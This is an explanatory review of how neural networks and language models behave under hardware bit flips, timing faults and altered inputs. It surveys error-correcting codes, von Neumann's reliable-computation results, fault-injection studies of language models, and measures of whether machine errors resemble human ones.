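# Neural networks under hardware noise, timing faults and altered inputs, and whether they err as people do

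## Faults, noise and how ordinary computers correct them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns its behavior from examples. Its design is loosely based on the brain. It has many simple units, each connected to many others, and it stores what it has learned in the strengths of those connections. People often infer from this likeness that a network, like a brain, should keep working on faulty or noisy hardware where ordinary software would fail, and that its mistakes should roughly resemble a person's.

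The claim that neural networks tolerate hardware faults has a long history. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, count intrinsic fault tolerance among the most important features of neural networks and cite the brain as a precedent, since its neurons die without apparent loss of function. Fault tolerance was a major motive for studying networks in the 2000s, according to *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019), which adds that existing methods offered rules of thumb and experiments but no guarantees. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, accepted that networks tolerate random bit flips, but noted that the evidence came mostly from networks that sort inputs into classes and disputed that the finding carries over to language models.

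### Networks and language models

A unit in a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a stored weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. In the version that Kulakov and colleagues describe, the unit fires if the sum exceeds a threshold and otherwise stays inactive. Units in many modern networks instead output zero if the sum is negative and the sum itself if it is positive. If such a unit has inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2 and the output is 0. If a fault flips the sign of the second weight, the sum and the output both become 4.

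A layer is a set of units that take the same inputs, and its outputs, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer. Every unit in a layer does the same kind of sum, so a computer can calculate the whole layer as one matrix product of activations and weights. By Sun and colleagues' count, such layers account for 94% of the computation in Llama2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, when it processes 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The simplest reason to expect networks to tolerate some errors is that a small error in one of the thousands of terms in a weighted sum barely changes the total, although a very large error in one term can outweigh all the others.

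A language model is a network that takes in text as tokens and computes a score for every possible next token. The software picks one, often the highest-scoring one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A wrong token therefore becomes part of the input to every later step, which cannot happen in a network that only assigns one label to one picture.

### What can go wrong

The most direct disturbance is a wrong value in the hardware. A cosmic ray or electromagnetic interference can flip a bit without lasting damage, while a manufacturing defect can make a processor return wrong results repeatedly. Khosla (2026) recounts in *Calibrating the Checksum* that Google traced wrong results to defective processor cores and Meta found them across its fleet of machines. Such errors are called silent data corruption because the computation finishes normally and gives no warning.

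The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit flips. Many AI chips use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's size) and seven for the digits. Flipping the lowest digit bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Bit flips also affect ordinary programs, but they do not always break them. In ASCII, the usual code for text, the character 8 is 00111000 and the character 9 is 00111001, so a single flip in a stored spreadsheet can turn an 8 into a 9, and the program continues with the wrong figure. A flip in an instruction or a memory address may well crash the program, while a flip in data that the program never reads again has no effect. Software is therefore not uniformly fragile, and any claim that neural networks tolerate faults better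 has to rest on measurements of how often faults cause errors in each.

Correct values can also arrive late or in the wrong order. Kulakov and colleagues point out that in a very large machine, a message between processors may arrive late or never. One of their examples is SpiNNaker, a brain-inspired computer planned with 50,000 chips, whose communication network drops packets it cannot forward. A program must then either stall while it waits for the missing value or continue with an old value or none.

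Altered inputs, such as a blurred photograph or a reworded question, differ from hardware faults because the hardware processing them is working correctly. Kulakov and colleagues call it a common misunderstanding to confuse tolerance of hardware faults with robustness to noisy inputs. For example, a network's ability to recognize a dog in a blurred photograph is not evidence that it would still work after an exponent bit flipped.

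Any of these disturbances may be random or deliberate. Sun and colleagues choose the weight and the bits to flip at random, which gives an estimate of the average damage, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. An attacker can flip bits in memory by repeatedly reading certain rows, which makes neighboring cells leak charge. Someone who knows a network well can also work out which small change to a picture will mislead it most. If only one weight in a million were critical, a network would seem almost perfectly tolerant in a test with random flips but would fail at the first flip by an attacker who knew which weight to hit.

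### What protection costs

Since about 1950, engineers have protected ordinary computers by adding redundant storage or computation. The crudest method is to keep a second copy of every bit. This doubles the storage, and as Phelps (2006) explains in *Constructing an Error Correcting Code*, it does not show which copy is wrong when the two disagree. A parity bit takes much less storage. The hardware adds one bit to a group, often a group of eight, and sets it so that the total number of 1s is odd. Any single flip makes the total even, which a check on reading detects. The check does not show which bit flipped, and it misses two flips because they make the total odd again.

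To repair a flipped bit, the hardware must locate it. Phelps explains how this works by giving each data bit a "name", a pattern of check bits that is unique to that bit and contains at least two 1s. The hardware combines the names of all data bits that equal 1, writing a 1 wherever two patterns differ and a 0 wherever they match, and stores the result beside the data. For example, four data bits might have the names 011, 101, 110 and 111 and hold the data 1010. The names of the first and third bits combine to 101, which is stored. If the second bit then flips, the data become 1110, and the names of the first three bits combine to 000. Combining this with the stored 101 gives 101, the name of the second bit, so the hardware flips that bit back.

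This small code fails when two bits flip. If the first and second bits both flip, the difference is 110, which is the name of the third bit, so the hardware wrongly changes that bit. Another check bit can give every name an odd number of 1s. Combining two such names always produces a pattern with an even number of 1s, which matches no name, so the hardware can at least report that it can't repair the word. A 64-bit word, the standard unit of computer memory, needs eight check bits, because seven supply only 57 suitable names and eight supply 120. Server memory therefore adds eight bits to every 64, an eighth more storage, to correct any one flip per word and detect any two. Three flips can still match a valid name and cause a false repair. Phelps explicitly assumes that triple flips are rare enough to ignore, but a failing chip that supplies several bits of the same word would violate that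 assumption.

An error-correcting code (ECC) of this kind protects only stored data. Daniels (2026) notes in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that airliners typically have ECC memory, but that it does not protect against flips in the processor's own cache or registers. According to Sun and colleagues, the graphics processors that run language models do protect their cache and registers. Their memory experiments therefore flip two bits at a time, since the hardware would correct a single flip. But no code on stored bits can check whether a multiplier produced the right number. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) treats silent corruption that gets past ECC as a major challenge for language models.

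Triple modular redundancy catches a wrong computation by doing it three times and taking the majority result. It needs three sets of hardware or three times the running time, plus a component to take the vote, and it fails if two copies go wrong in the same way. John von Neumann proved in the 1950s that repeated voting can make unreliable parts compute reliably, provided that each part fails rarely enough. *An Investigation of the Fault Sensitivity of Four Benchmark Workloads* applied the idea in software, running four ordinary programs three times over with a vote. Under single bit flips in memory and registers, this covered between 94.6% and 99.2% of the errors.

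On October 30, 2025, an Airbus A320 had an in-flight upset at 35,000 feet that left 22 people with minor injuries. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The remedy for the affected aircraft was to return to an earlier version of the software. Daniels suspects that the newer version contained a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that it lacked triple copies of critical data. This is a guess, since the official investigation was still open when Daniels wrote. If it is right, the upset happened because the newer software had weaker protection, not because the radiation was worse than before.

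A checksum on a matrix product takes much less computation than a vote, and it suits neural networks because most of their computation is matrix products. Huang and Abraham introduced the method in 1984. Suppose the matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. These totals can also be computed with less work and without using C. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by that pair gives 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93. If a flipped bit turns the 22 into 30, the first row of C adds up to 49 instead of 41, so some entry in that row is too large by 8. The same procedure on the columns gives expected totals of 62 and 72, but the second column of the damaged C adds up to 80. The bad entry must therefore be in the first row and second column, and subtracting 8 restores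 it.

On matrices this small, the check saves no computation. For two square matrices with 4,096 rows, however, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check on its rows takes about 17 million. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reduces the overhead further in language models by checking only selected layers, on the grounds that the layers can correct some errors themselves. It reports that this recovers most of the accuracy lost to faults with a fraction of the overhead of checking every layer.

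Computers round their results, so the two routes disagree slightly even on sound hardware, and the check needs a tolerance. The classical formula for the tolerance is valid only if the number of terms in each sum, multiplied by the rounding unit, is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, that figure is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in bfloat16. Khosla therefore measured the disagreement over 20,000 fault-free products, set a tolerance meant to raise one false alarm in a million products, and then flipped bits in finished results. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent, short of the 90% target Khosla had set in advance, and none of 600 flips in the lowest digits. Khosla also cites tests by Ma and colleagues in which a 32-bit checksum failed to flag the corruption on 14 of 15 real faulty machines. Whether undetected flips do any harm depends on the network.

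### Graceful degradation

All these schemes are designed to recover the exact answer. An error-correcting code restores the original bits exactly if the errors stay within its limit, but beyond that limit correction is not guaranteed. A neural network's performance may instead fall gradually as damage grows. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) defines graceful degradation this way and attributes it to networks trained with dropout, which switches off units at random during training. Its test network had only two hidden layers of ten units each, which is weak evidence for a general property.

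Kulakov and colleagues are more careful, allowing that a network may tolerate a limited number of faults and then fail abruptly past some threshold. The older studies they review also reach different conclusions. Tai found that one simple type of memory network tolerated the loss of up to 40% of its units, but Carter and Segee found that networks do not always tolerate such losses, and Nijhuis and colleagues concluded that networks need the right training to do so.

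A common explanation for this tolerance is that the network has more units than its task requires, so the surplus covers for the missing ones. Von Seelen and Mallot doubted this because they thought a network uses all its resources to balance accuracy against computing time. If spare capacity is the source of the tolerance, the extra units add to the network's cost, much as a third copy of a flight computer adds to an aircraft's. Gradual decline is also more useful for labeling photos, where a few more mistakes are tolerable, than for keeping bank balances, where even small errors are hardly acceptable.

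### What it means for errors to be alike

The claim that networks err as people do could mean that the two err equally often, that they err on the same items, or that they give the same wrong answers, such as both mistaking the same blurred cat for a fox. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) measure all three, as accuracy, error consistency and misclassification agreement, and stress that human-level accuracy does not entail alignment with people.

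An equal error rate is weak evidence that two observers err alike, because many different patterns of error produce the same rate. An observer who misses 10 pictures out of 100 could miss any of about 17 trillion sets of ten. If each picture has to go into one of 16 categories, each miss can also be any of 15 wrong answers. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) note more generally in *Beyond accuracy* that two systems can reach similar accuracy with very different strategies.

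Raw agreement is misleading too, because two accurate observers will agree on most images simply by both being right, as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) warns. In the example with 100 pictures, two observers who err independently will both be right or both be wrong on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, but they will share only about one miss. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced for this comparison, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so independent observers score zero.

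*H-ARC* (2024) compared people's wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with those of systems built on two language models of the time, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few colored grids and draw the next one. Both groups' answers were similarly far from the correct grid, but the wrong grids themselves differed substantially. People got the grid's dimensions wrong in between a quarter and a third of their failed attempts, compared with about 8% and 10% for the two systems.

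Errors on the same items are better evidence of a shared strategy, but they may only reflect that some pictures are hard for any observer, whatever its method. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Error consistency also does not distinguish between different wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the extreme case of two models that get every item wrong, with different wrong answers, and still count as perfectly consistent.

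Misclassification agreement fills that gap by recording how often two observers choose the same wrong label on items that both got wrong. It doesn't show how many such items there are, so a high value can come from only a few pictures. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) instead compares answers directly with human choices, right or wrong, in tests of how vision models group shapes and objects. With any of these measures, people also have to be compared with one another. Xu and colleagues found that people's errors agreed much less on pictures so distorted that people could only guess, and no network could reasonably be expected to match a human pattern there.

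## Reliable networks from unreliable neurons: what has been proved

Error-correcting memory relies on the circuit that checks the stored bits to work every time, and triple voting relies in the same way on the component that counts the votes. If every part can fail, adding more parts may not help. Von Neumann (1952) studied this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, using idealized neurons that are either on or off. Each neuron gives the wrong output with the same small probability, independently of the others.

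In *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) distinguish error correction from fault tolerance, which people often confuse. Error correction repairs a damaged value using parts that work perfectly. Fault tolerance, in their sense, means computing reliably when the parts that do the repairs are faulty too.

Without any repair, errors accumulate. Von Neumann gave the example of a single unit that stores one bit by feeding its output back to itself. If the unit fails 1% of the time, the bit has only about a 57% chance of being right after 100 cycles.

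### Voting with voters that fail

Suppose three independent copies of a signal are each wrong with probability e. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong or all three are, which has probability 3e² − 2e³. The unit that takes the vote also fails, with probability f. Its output is wrong if it works and the majority is wrong, or if it fails and the majority is right, so the new error rate is

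e′ = f + (1 − 2f)(3e² − 2e³).

If f = 0.01 and signals start out wrong 20% of the time, one round of voting lowers the error rate to 11.2%. The next four rounds lower it to 4.4%, 1.6%, 1.07% and 1.03%, where it stays. If the signals started out perfect, their error rate would rise to the same 1.03%. A chain of a thousand rounds is therefore as reliable as a chain of ten, even though voters can fail in every round.

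This works only if the voters fail rarely enough. When e is close to 50%, a perfect vote among three multiplies its distance from 50% by about 1.5, while the voter's own failures multiply that distance by 1 − 2f. The product of these factors exceeds 1 only if f is below 1/6, or about 16.7%. With f = 0.2, the product is 0.9. If 5% of the signals are wrong at first, 20%, 26% and 30% are wrong after one, two and three rounds, and the share eventually approaches 50%, where the signals carry no information.

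Voting only cleans up a signal, and a machine also has to compute with it. When a unit's inputs are meant to differ, correct inputs no longer outvote wrong ones, so the inputs' error rates roughly add up. With computing steps between the votes, von Neumann could prove reliability only for parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time. Each further step also tripled the number of parts, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many parts as the unprotected version, a figure he estimated to be somewhat larger than the number of electrons in the universe.

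His second design carries each bit on a bundle of many lines. If more than 93% of the lines are on, the bundle stands for 1, and if fewer than 7% are on, it stands for 0. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each computing step, a restoring step shuffles the lines and recombines them, which pushes the share of active lines back toward 0% or 100%. The lines are shuffled because those with a common origin tend to be wrong together. This design tolerates parts that fail up to 1.07% of the time. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 lines malfunctions in about two in ten billion. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors, and he called the technique impractical for the hardware of the day.

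Later designs need much smaller bundles. Tan and Chuang (2023), in *Resource savings from fault-tolerant circuit design*, calculated bundle sizes for gates that also fail 0.5% of the time. By their formulas, keeping malfunctions to one in a trillion takes roughly 7,700 lines with two layers of repair gates after each step, but about 315 with four. They acknowledge, however, that standard transistor gates fail so rarely that light error checks in software are often the better choice. They expect full fault tolerance to matter more for very small or low-power devices.

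### Exact limits, and the last gate

Von Neumann's percentages were limits of his own designs, and better designs might have tolerated more. Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable computation by formulas in the presence of noise*, gave a general argument about what noise makes impossible, but not the limiting failure rate. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found the exact limit for one important case, circuits of two-input NAND gates in which each gate feeds only one other gate. A NAND gate outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. Reliable computation is possible if the gates' failure probability is below (3 − √7)/4, about 8.856%, and impossible if it is higher.

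Gates with more inputs can tolerate more noise. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) found the limit for gates with an odd number of inputs. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024) lists their formula, which gives 1/6 for three inputs and about 23% for five. Unger (2010) objects to the assumption behind the 8.856% result that all gates fail at exactly the same rate. To meet that assumption, a manufacturer who can only make unreliable gates would have to keep their failure rates very consistent.

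An answer that leaves the machine on a single wire can't be more reliable than the last gate, however reliable the earlier gates are. This is why the chance of error in the voting example never fell below 1%. One solution is to define reliability so that it allows some error. *Reliable computation by noisy random Boolean formulas* treats a circuit as reliable if its chance of error stays below 1/2 even on the worst input. Tan and colleagues instead set a maximum chance of error for all inputs. This maximum can't be smaller than the last gate's failure rate, but it need not grow with the length of the calculation.

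Proving that errors can be made arbitrarily rare requires a different definition of the output. In the version of von Neumann's construction that Zlokapa and colleagues give, the answer stays on a bundle of wires and counts as correct if most of them are right. The bundle still has to be read. Tan and Chuang assume a perfect or highly reliable encoder at the start and decoder at the end, and argue that these add negligible overhead to a long calculation. Their argument seems reasonable, but the assumption means that the machine as a whole is not made entirely of unreliable parts.

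### Why copying works poorly against continuous noise

Real neurons and the units of most artificial networks do not pass on clean 0s and 1s, so Zlokapa and colleagues consider two disturbances. The first is synaptic failure, which occurs with probability p and makes a connection deliver 0 instead of its proper value. The second is continuous noise, which adds to every output a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

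Von Neumann's approach still works for synaptic failures if the median replaces the majority. If three copies of a unit give 2.0, 2.0 and 0, their median is 2.0, the correct value. Computing the median takes four more units, which can also fail, and the network tolerates a failure rate of up to about 3.72%.

Continuous noise is harder to remove because it affects every copy. If the correct value is 2 and three copies give 2.1, 1.8 and 2.3, every copy is wrong, and so is the median. Averaging N copies reduces the noise only from σ to σ/√N, so a tenfold cut takes 100 copies and a thousandfold cut takes a million. Adding copies reduces errors much faster with bits. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, an error-free majority vote among three copies gives the wrong answer about three times in 10,000, and a vote among five about once in 100,000.

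A bit has only two legitimate values, so a slightly noisy bit can be rounded to the nearer one. Zlokapa and colleagues compare two NAND gates whose signals are −1 and 1. The gate that rounds its inputs first can support reliable computation with noise up to about σ = 0.74, while the limit is only about 0.34 for the gate that computes directly with the noisy values. An ordinary network has no such rounding, because 0.31 and 0.32 are both valid activations.

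### A network built on the grid-cell code

Zlokapa and colleagues used a better code, taken from the brain's grid cells. These cells, in the mammalian entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced places. Different groups of cells have different spacings. One group alone doesn't determine the animal's position, because its pattern repeats, but several groups together do, much as the hour and minute hands of a clock together give the time.

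The encoder turns a number x into a list of phases by dividing x by each spacing λ and keeping only the fraction. The spacings, which the paper calls moduli, are whole numbers with no common factor. With spacings of 3, 5 and 7, the number 38 becomes 0.667, 0.600 and 0.429, and 0 becomes three zeros. These spacings could distinguish 105 whole numbers, but the code leaves most of them unused so that a noisy list of phases is still closer to the phases of the right number than to those of any other permitted number.

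To build a logic gate, let the number 0 stand for the bit 0 and 38 for the bit 1. The network adds the phases of the two inputs, which is equivalent to adding the numbers, so the permitted sums are 0, 38 and 76. Suppose one input bit is 1 and the other is 0, and noise has shifted all three phases of the sum upward by a tenth of a cycle.

The decoder scores each permitted sum by adding up the cosines of the differences between its phases and the noisy ones. A perfect match gives a cosine of 1. Here 38 scores about 2.4, 0 scores −1.2 and 76 scores −2.4, so the decoder picks 38. The encoder then produces fresh phases for the gate's answer. A NAND gate outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1, so the answer is again 38. As long as the decoder picks the right sum, the old noise disappears and only the new noise from the encoder remains. All the units in the encoder and decoder are noisy too, so this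 is fault tolerance and not just error correction.

More moduli make a wrong choice less likely. The right candidate's score grows in proportion to the number of moduli, M, while the random spread in the scores grows only with the square root of M. For a chance of error q, the network needs approximately

M = exp(aσ²) × (1 + 2σ²) × log(1/q),

where a is a constant that depends on the network. Going from one error in a thousand to one in a million therefore only doubles M. In a simulated network that multiplied two-bit numbers, the number of neurons grew as the theory predicted.

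The number of moduli also rises steeply with the noise. In this formula a is at least 4π², about 39, so at σ = 0.5 the exponential factor alone is above 19,000. Grid cells have only about ten different spacings, but the brain has between 1,000 and 10,000 copies of each, and Zlokapa and colleagues added this repetition to their design. Averaging R copies divides σ² by R, so 3,000 copies reduce a noise of 0.5 to about 0.009, which ten moduli can handle easily. Copying works poorly on its own, but in this design it removes most of the noise and the grid code handles the rest.

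The copies also make up for failed synapses. If each of 3,000 signals has a 50% chance of failing, the number that arrive is nearly always within about 55 of 1,500, so the network can double the total. This works only if the failure rate is known in advance, because it is built into the weights. An outer layer of error correction, taken from Evans and Pippenger, handles the remaining errors as long as each neural NAND gate fails less than 8.856% of the time.

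With 10 moduli and 3,000 repetitions, the network can compute reliably with noise up to about σ = 1.4 and a synaptic failure rate up to about 0.7. Zlokapa and colleagues estimate that both are about 0.5 in biological neurons, where outputs run from 0 to 1 and average about 0.5. Their noise estimate may be a little low. They cite evidence that the variance of a neuron's output is about equal to its mean, which would make σ about 0.7, but that is still half the noise the network can tolerate.

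This is a large improvement on von Neumann's 1952 results. According to *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, he was unhappy with them because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. The new design is no smaller, though. Ten moduli with 3,000 copies each require 30,000 units just to hold the phases of one value, about the same as the 20,000 to 30,000 lines per bundle that von Neumann calculated for the human nervous system.

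### How many units an ordinary network can lose

In *When Neurons Fail* (2017), El Mhamdi and Guerraoui ask how many units of an existing network with no special code can stop working before its output becomes unacceptable, if nobody retrains it. Suppose the output must stay within ε of the correct value, and the intact network stays within a smaller distance, ε′. The difference, ε − ε′, is the network's spare accuracy.

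In a network with one layer of units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, losing a unit changes the result by at most the size of that unit's outgoing weight. The network can therefore lose any set of units up to the number

(ε − ε′) / w,

where w is the largest such weight. If the permitted error is 0.10, the intact network's error is at most 0.04 and the largest weight is 0.01, the network can lose any six units. With a largest weight of 0.001 it can lose any sixty. The formula covers the worst case, in which the units with the largest weights all fail on an input that made them fully active, so random failures would usually do less damage.

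El Mhamdi and Guerraoui point out that a network with the fewest units that can do its task has no spare accuracy to lose. Using small weights also requires more units to add up to the same result. Their theorem fits the common explanation that networks tolerate damage because they are larger than necessary, but it adds the condition that the work has to be spread over many units with small weights.

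In deeper networks, an error can grow on its way to the output. In the worst case, each later layer multiplies it by the number of working units in the layer, their largest incoming weight and the steepest slope of the function the units apply. With 100 working units per layer, weights up to 0.1 and a slope of 1/4, an error can grow by a factor of 2.5 per layer, or about 9,500 over ten layers. With weights no larger than 0.02, it would at least halve at each layer. Because real errors partly cancel, the bound probably far overestimates the growth in most networks, which would make it of little use for them.

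A unit that sends a wrong value can do much more harm than one that sends nothing. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that no network can tolerate even one unit that sends arbitrary values if the size of those values is unlimited. This matters for digital hardware, where one flipped exponent bit can make a value enormous. To avoid the problem, they assume that connections have a limited capacity, as biological synapses do. An engineer could get a similar effect by clipping extreme values.

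The same bounds cover signals that arrive late. If a layer can tolerate losing five units, the next layer can count the five slowest as zero instead of waiting for them. The output may differ from the full network's, but it stays within the permitted error.

Random failures are a milder test than the worst case, but calculating their effect exactly is NP-hard, so it is infeasible in practice for large networks. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* gives two extreme examples. One network averages 1,000 inputs of 1, and the other copies the first input and ignores the rest. If each input fails with probability 0.001, both lose 0.1% of their output on average. The first network's loss is nearly always tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.001, while the second usually loses nothing but loses its whole output one time in a thousand. The paper's general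 result requires rare failures, at least about 100 units per layer, and neighboring units that do similar things.

### Trained networks and brains

These theorems prove that somebody could build a reliable network from unreliable neurons, but not that training produces one. Zlokapa and colleagues chose the spacings, the decoder's weights and its cosine functions to make their code work, and ordinary training does not require a decoder that removes noise between layers. A trained network might develop some protection of its own, but experiments would have to show that.

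El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bounds apply to trained networks but are hard to use in practice. Using them requires knowing ε′, the intact network's largest error on any possible input. For a task such as recognizing photographs, people can't calculate ε′ because they know the right answers only for a limited set of examples. The bounds also assume that each unit's output has a maximum, which isn't true of many modern units.

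Another weakness is that all the constructions rely on copies failing independently. Von Neumann himself called his assumption of a constant, independent failure rate unrealistic. If an event such as a drop in voltage disturbs every copy at once in one run out of a thousand, adding copies won't bring the error rate below about one in a thousand.

The evidence that brains compute in this way is suggestive at best. Experiments support the view that grid cells store an animal's position in a code that resists noise. Zlokapa and colleagues themselves extended this code to logic gates, and they say that without experiments it remains uncertain whether the brain computes in this fault-tolerant way. Von Neumann had similar doubts about his bundles. He noted that nerves are bundles of fibers, but also that they seem to send quantities by the frequency of their pulses, that chemical processes play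 a part, and that the brain seems to need far fewer successive steps than a computer. Errors have less chance to build up over fewer steps, so a brain may not need such thorough repair.

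## Bit flips in a running language model

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui proved that a single unit can ruin a network if there is no limit on the size of the values it sends. One flipped bit in a language model can come close to this. Many models use float16, a 16-bit format like bfloat16 but with five exponent bits instead of eight and ten fraction bits instead of seven. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of 0.5 gives about 0.5005, while flipping the top exponent bit gives 32,768. That is huge for a weight, but far less than the same flip gives in bfloat16.

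### One dangerous bit in sixteen

In both 16-bit formats, the top exponent bit is 0 for any number between -2 and 2. As long as that bit stays 0, changing the other 15 bits can't move the number outside this range. Nearly all weights in a language model are much closer to zero than 2, so only one of the 16 bits in each can make it very large. Flipping the next exponent bit of 0.5 in float16, for instance, gives about 0.002, which is almost the same as removing the weight.

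*Not All Errors Are Equal* reports a test of Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, on yes-or-no questions. Without faults, the model got 84% right. Flipping the top exponent bit of one activation lowered this to 63%, while flipping any other bit left it at 80% or higher.

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculated the expected damage for several number formats, assuming that each bit flips independently with probability p. In an integer, flipping bit k adds or subtracts exactly 2ᵏ. If p is small, the expected squared error of a weight with B bits is therefore about

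p × (4ᴮ − 1) / 3.

If each bit flips with probability p, the expected squared error in an 8-bit integer weight is about 21,845p, measured in squared steps. If 127 steps cover the range from 0 to 1, this is about 1.35p. For a float16 weight of 0.5, the top exponent bit alone adds about a billion times p. If one bit in a million flips, the expected squared error is about 0.0000014 for the integer and about 1,070 for the float16 number.

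Developers often round a model's weights to 8-bit or 4-bit integers to save memory, which also helps protect the model against bit flips. Sun and colleagues flipped two random bits in a weight of integer versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and the models kept nearly all their performance. Among the floating-point versions, float16 did best and bfloat16 worst. The integers need a shared scale factor, and Bacellar and colleagues note that a flip in this factor can distort a whole layer. But each layer has so few scale factors that random flips rarely hit one.

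### One fault per answer

Sun and colleagues carried out over 13 million fault injections, mostly on models with seven or eight billion weights. Each run had one fault, either one or two flipped bits in an activation or two flipped bits in a stored weight. On average, performance fell by 2.28% compared with fault-free runs. The largest drop was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B on school math problems with two flipped bits in a weight.

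Damaged weights did more harm than damaged activations because a model uses the same weights for every token. A wrong weight makes one unit's output wrong for all tokens, and the next layer spreads the error to all its outputs. A wrong activation affects only one token at first, and it usually passes through a normalization step before it reaches other tokens. This step rescales a token's activations to a standard overall size. In a layer with 4,096 activations, it limits each one to 64 times the typical size. If the wrong activation is very large, the step also shrinks the token's other activations almost to zero.

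Faults lowered performance more on written answers (3.2% on average) than on multiple-choice answers (1.65%). In the multiple-choice tests, the model only scored the options, and a small change in the scores usually left the same option on top. In a written answer, one wrong token can cause errors in everything that follows. In one math problem, a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign in the second step, and the final answer was wrong.

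Math was the most vulnerable task, but writing out the reasoning helped. When the models reasoned step by step, faults in activations barely changed the share of correct answers, because the models sometimes recovered from a wrong token. Faults in weights lowered the share by about a tenth, less than when the models gave only a final number. The test somewhat favored reasoning, though. The activation faults occurred only during the reasoning, not the final answer. Each answer also had exactly one fault, whereas on real hardware a longer answer would take more computation and so be exposed to more faults.

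Sun and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and tolerance of bit flips in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. This doesn't support the explanation that networks tolerate bit flips because they have spare capacity, since larger models should then tolerate more. The explanation could still be right, because larger models may use their extra units for harder tasks.

### What average accuracy hides

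The results for math problems suggest that the 2.28% loss came from a few useless answers while the rest were fine, rather than from every answer getting slightly worse. After a memory fault, 13.28% of outputs contained repeated or meaningless tokens, compared with about 1% after a computation fault. Flips confined to the fraction bits never produced such text.

Two random flips in a 16-bit weight hit the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time, close to both the 13.28% of garbled outputs and the 13.09% loss for Qwen2.5-7B. This suggests that nearly every flip of that bit ruined the model's answer and almost all other flips had no effect. The mild average damage would then come from a small share of ruined runs rather than from graceful degradation within each run.

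In most other conditions, more than half of the wrong answers were fluent text with a false statement or a miscalculation. Such errors are probably more dangerous than gibberish because a reader has no obvious reason to distrust them, but an accuracy score counts both the same. A multiple-choice score doesn't measure the quality of a model's writing, and the math score depends only on the final number, so a garbled explanation that ends in the right number counts as correct.

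Faults can also turn wrong answers into right ones. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose under computation faults. These gains offset losses in the average, so the average understates how many answers changed.

### When and where a fault does most harm

*Not All Errors Are Equal* divides a run into three stages: reading the prompt, producing the first token of the answer, and producing the rest. Its experiments flipped one bit per run in three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on two of the paper's 13 tasks.

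| Stage of the fault | Yes-or-no questions, activation fault | Yes-or-no questions, weight fault | Programming, activation fault | Programming, weight fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 83.7 | 83.7 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Reading the prompt | 82.8 | 82.1 | 40.2 | 38.2 |
| First token | 79.5 | 83.1 | 38.5 | 37.4 |
| Later tokens | 83.7 | 83.7 | 42.0 | 41.9 |

On the yes-or-no questions, the first token is the answer, so later faults cannot change it. At that token, a wrong activation did more harm than a wrong weight, the opposite of Sun and colleagues' overall result. According to the paper, a wrong activation feeds directly into the answer, while a weight that goes wrong at this stage has little time to do damage because the model has already read the prompt with the correct weight. On programming tasks, where the model keeps using the damaged weight for many more tokens, weight faults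 did more harm at every stage.

Among the later tokens, faults early in the answer did more harm than faults near the end. In one math problem, the experimenters injected 100 faults at every fourth token. At most of these points nearly every answer stayed correct, but at two, accuracy fell by up to 10%. The paper suggests, but does not establish, that these were tokens the reasoning depended on, such as numbers in a calculation.

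The fault's position in the network mattered less than its timing. Phi-3.5-mini, which has 32 blocks of layers, got 85.2% right on a science test without faults. Activation faults in any of the first 29 blocks lowered this to between 81.3% and 82.2%. Faults in the last three blocks lowered it to about 80.3%, because fewer later layers remain to dampen the errors.

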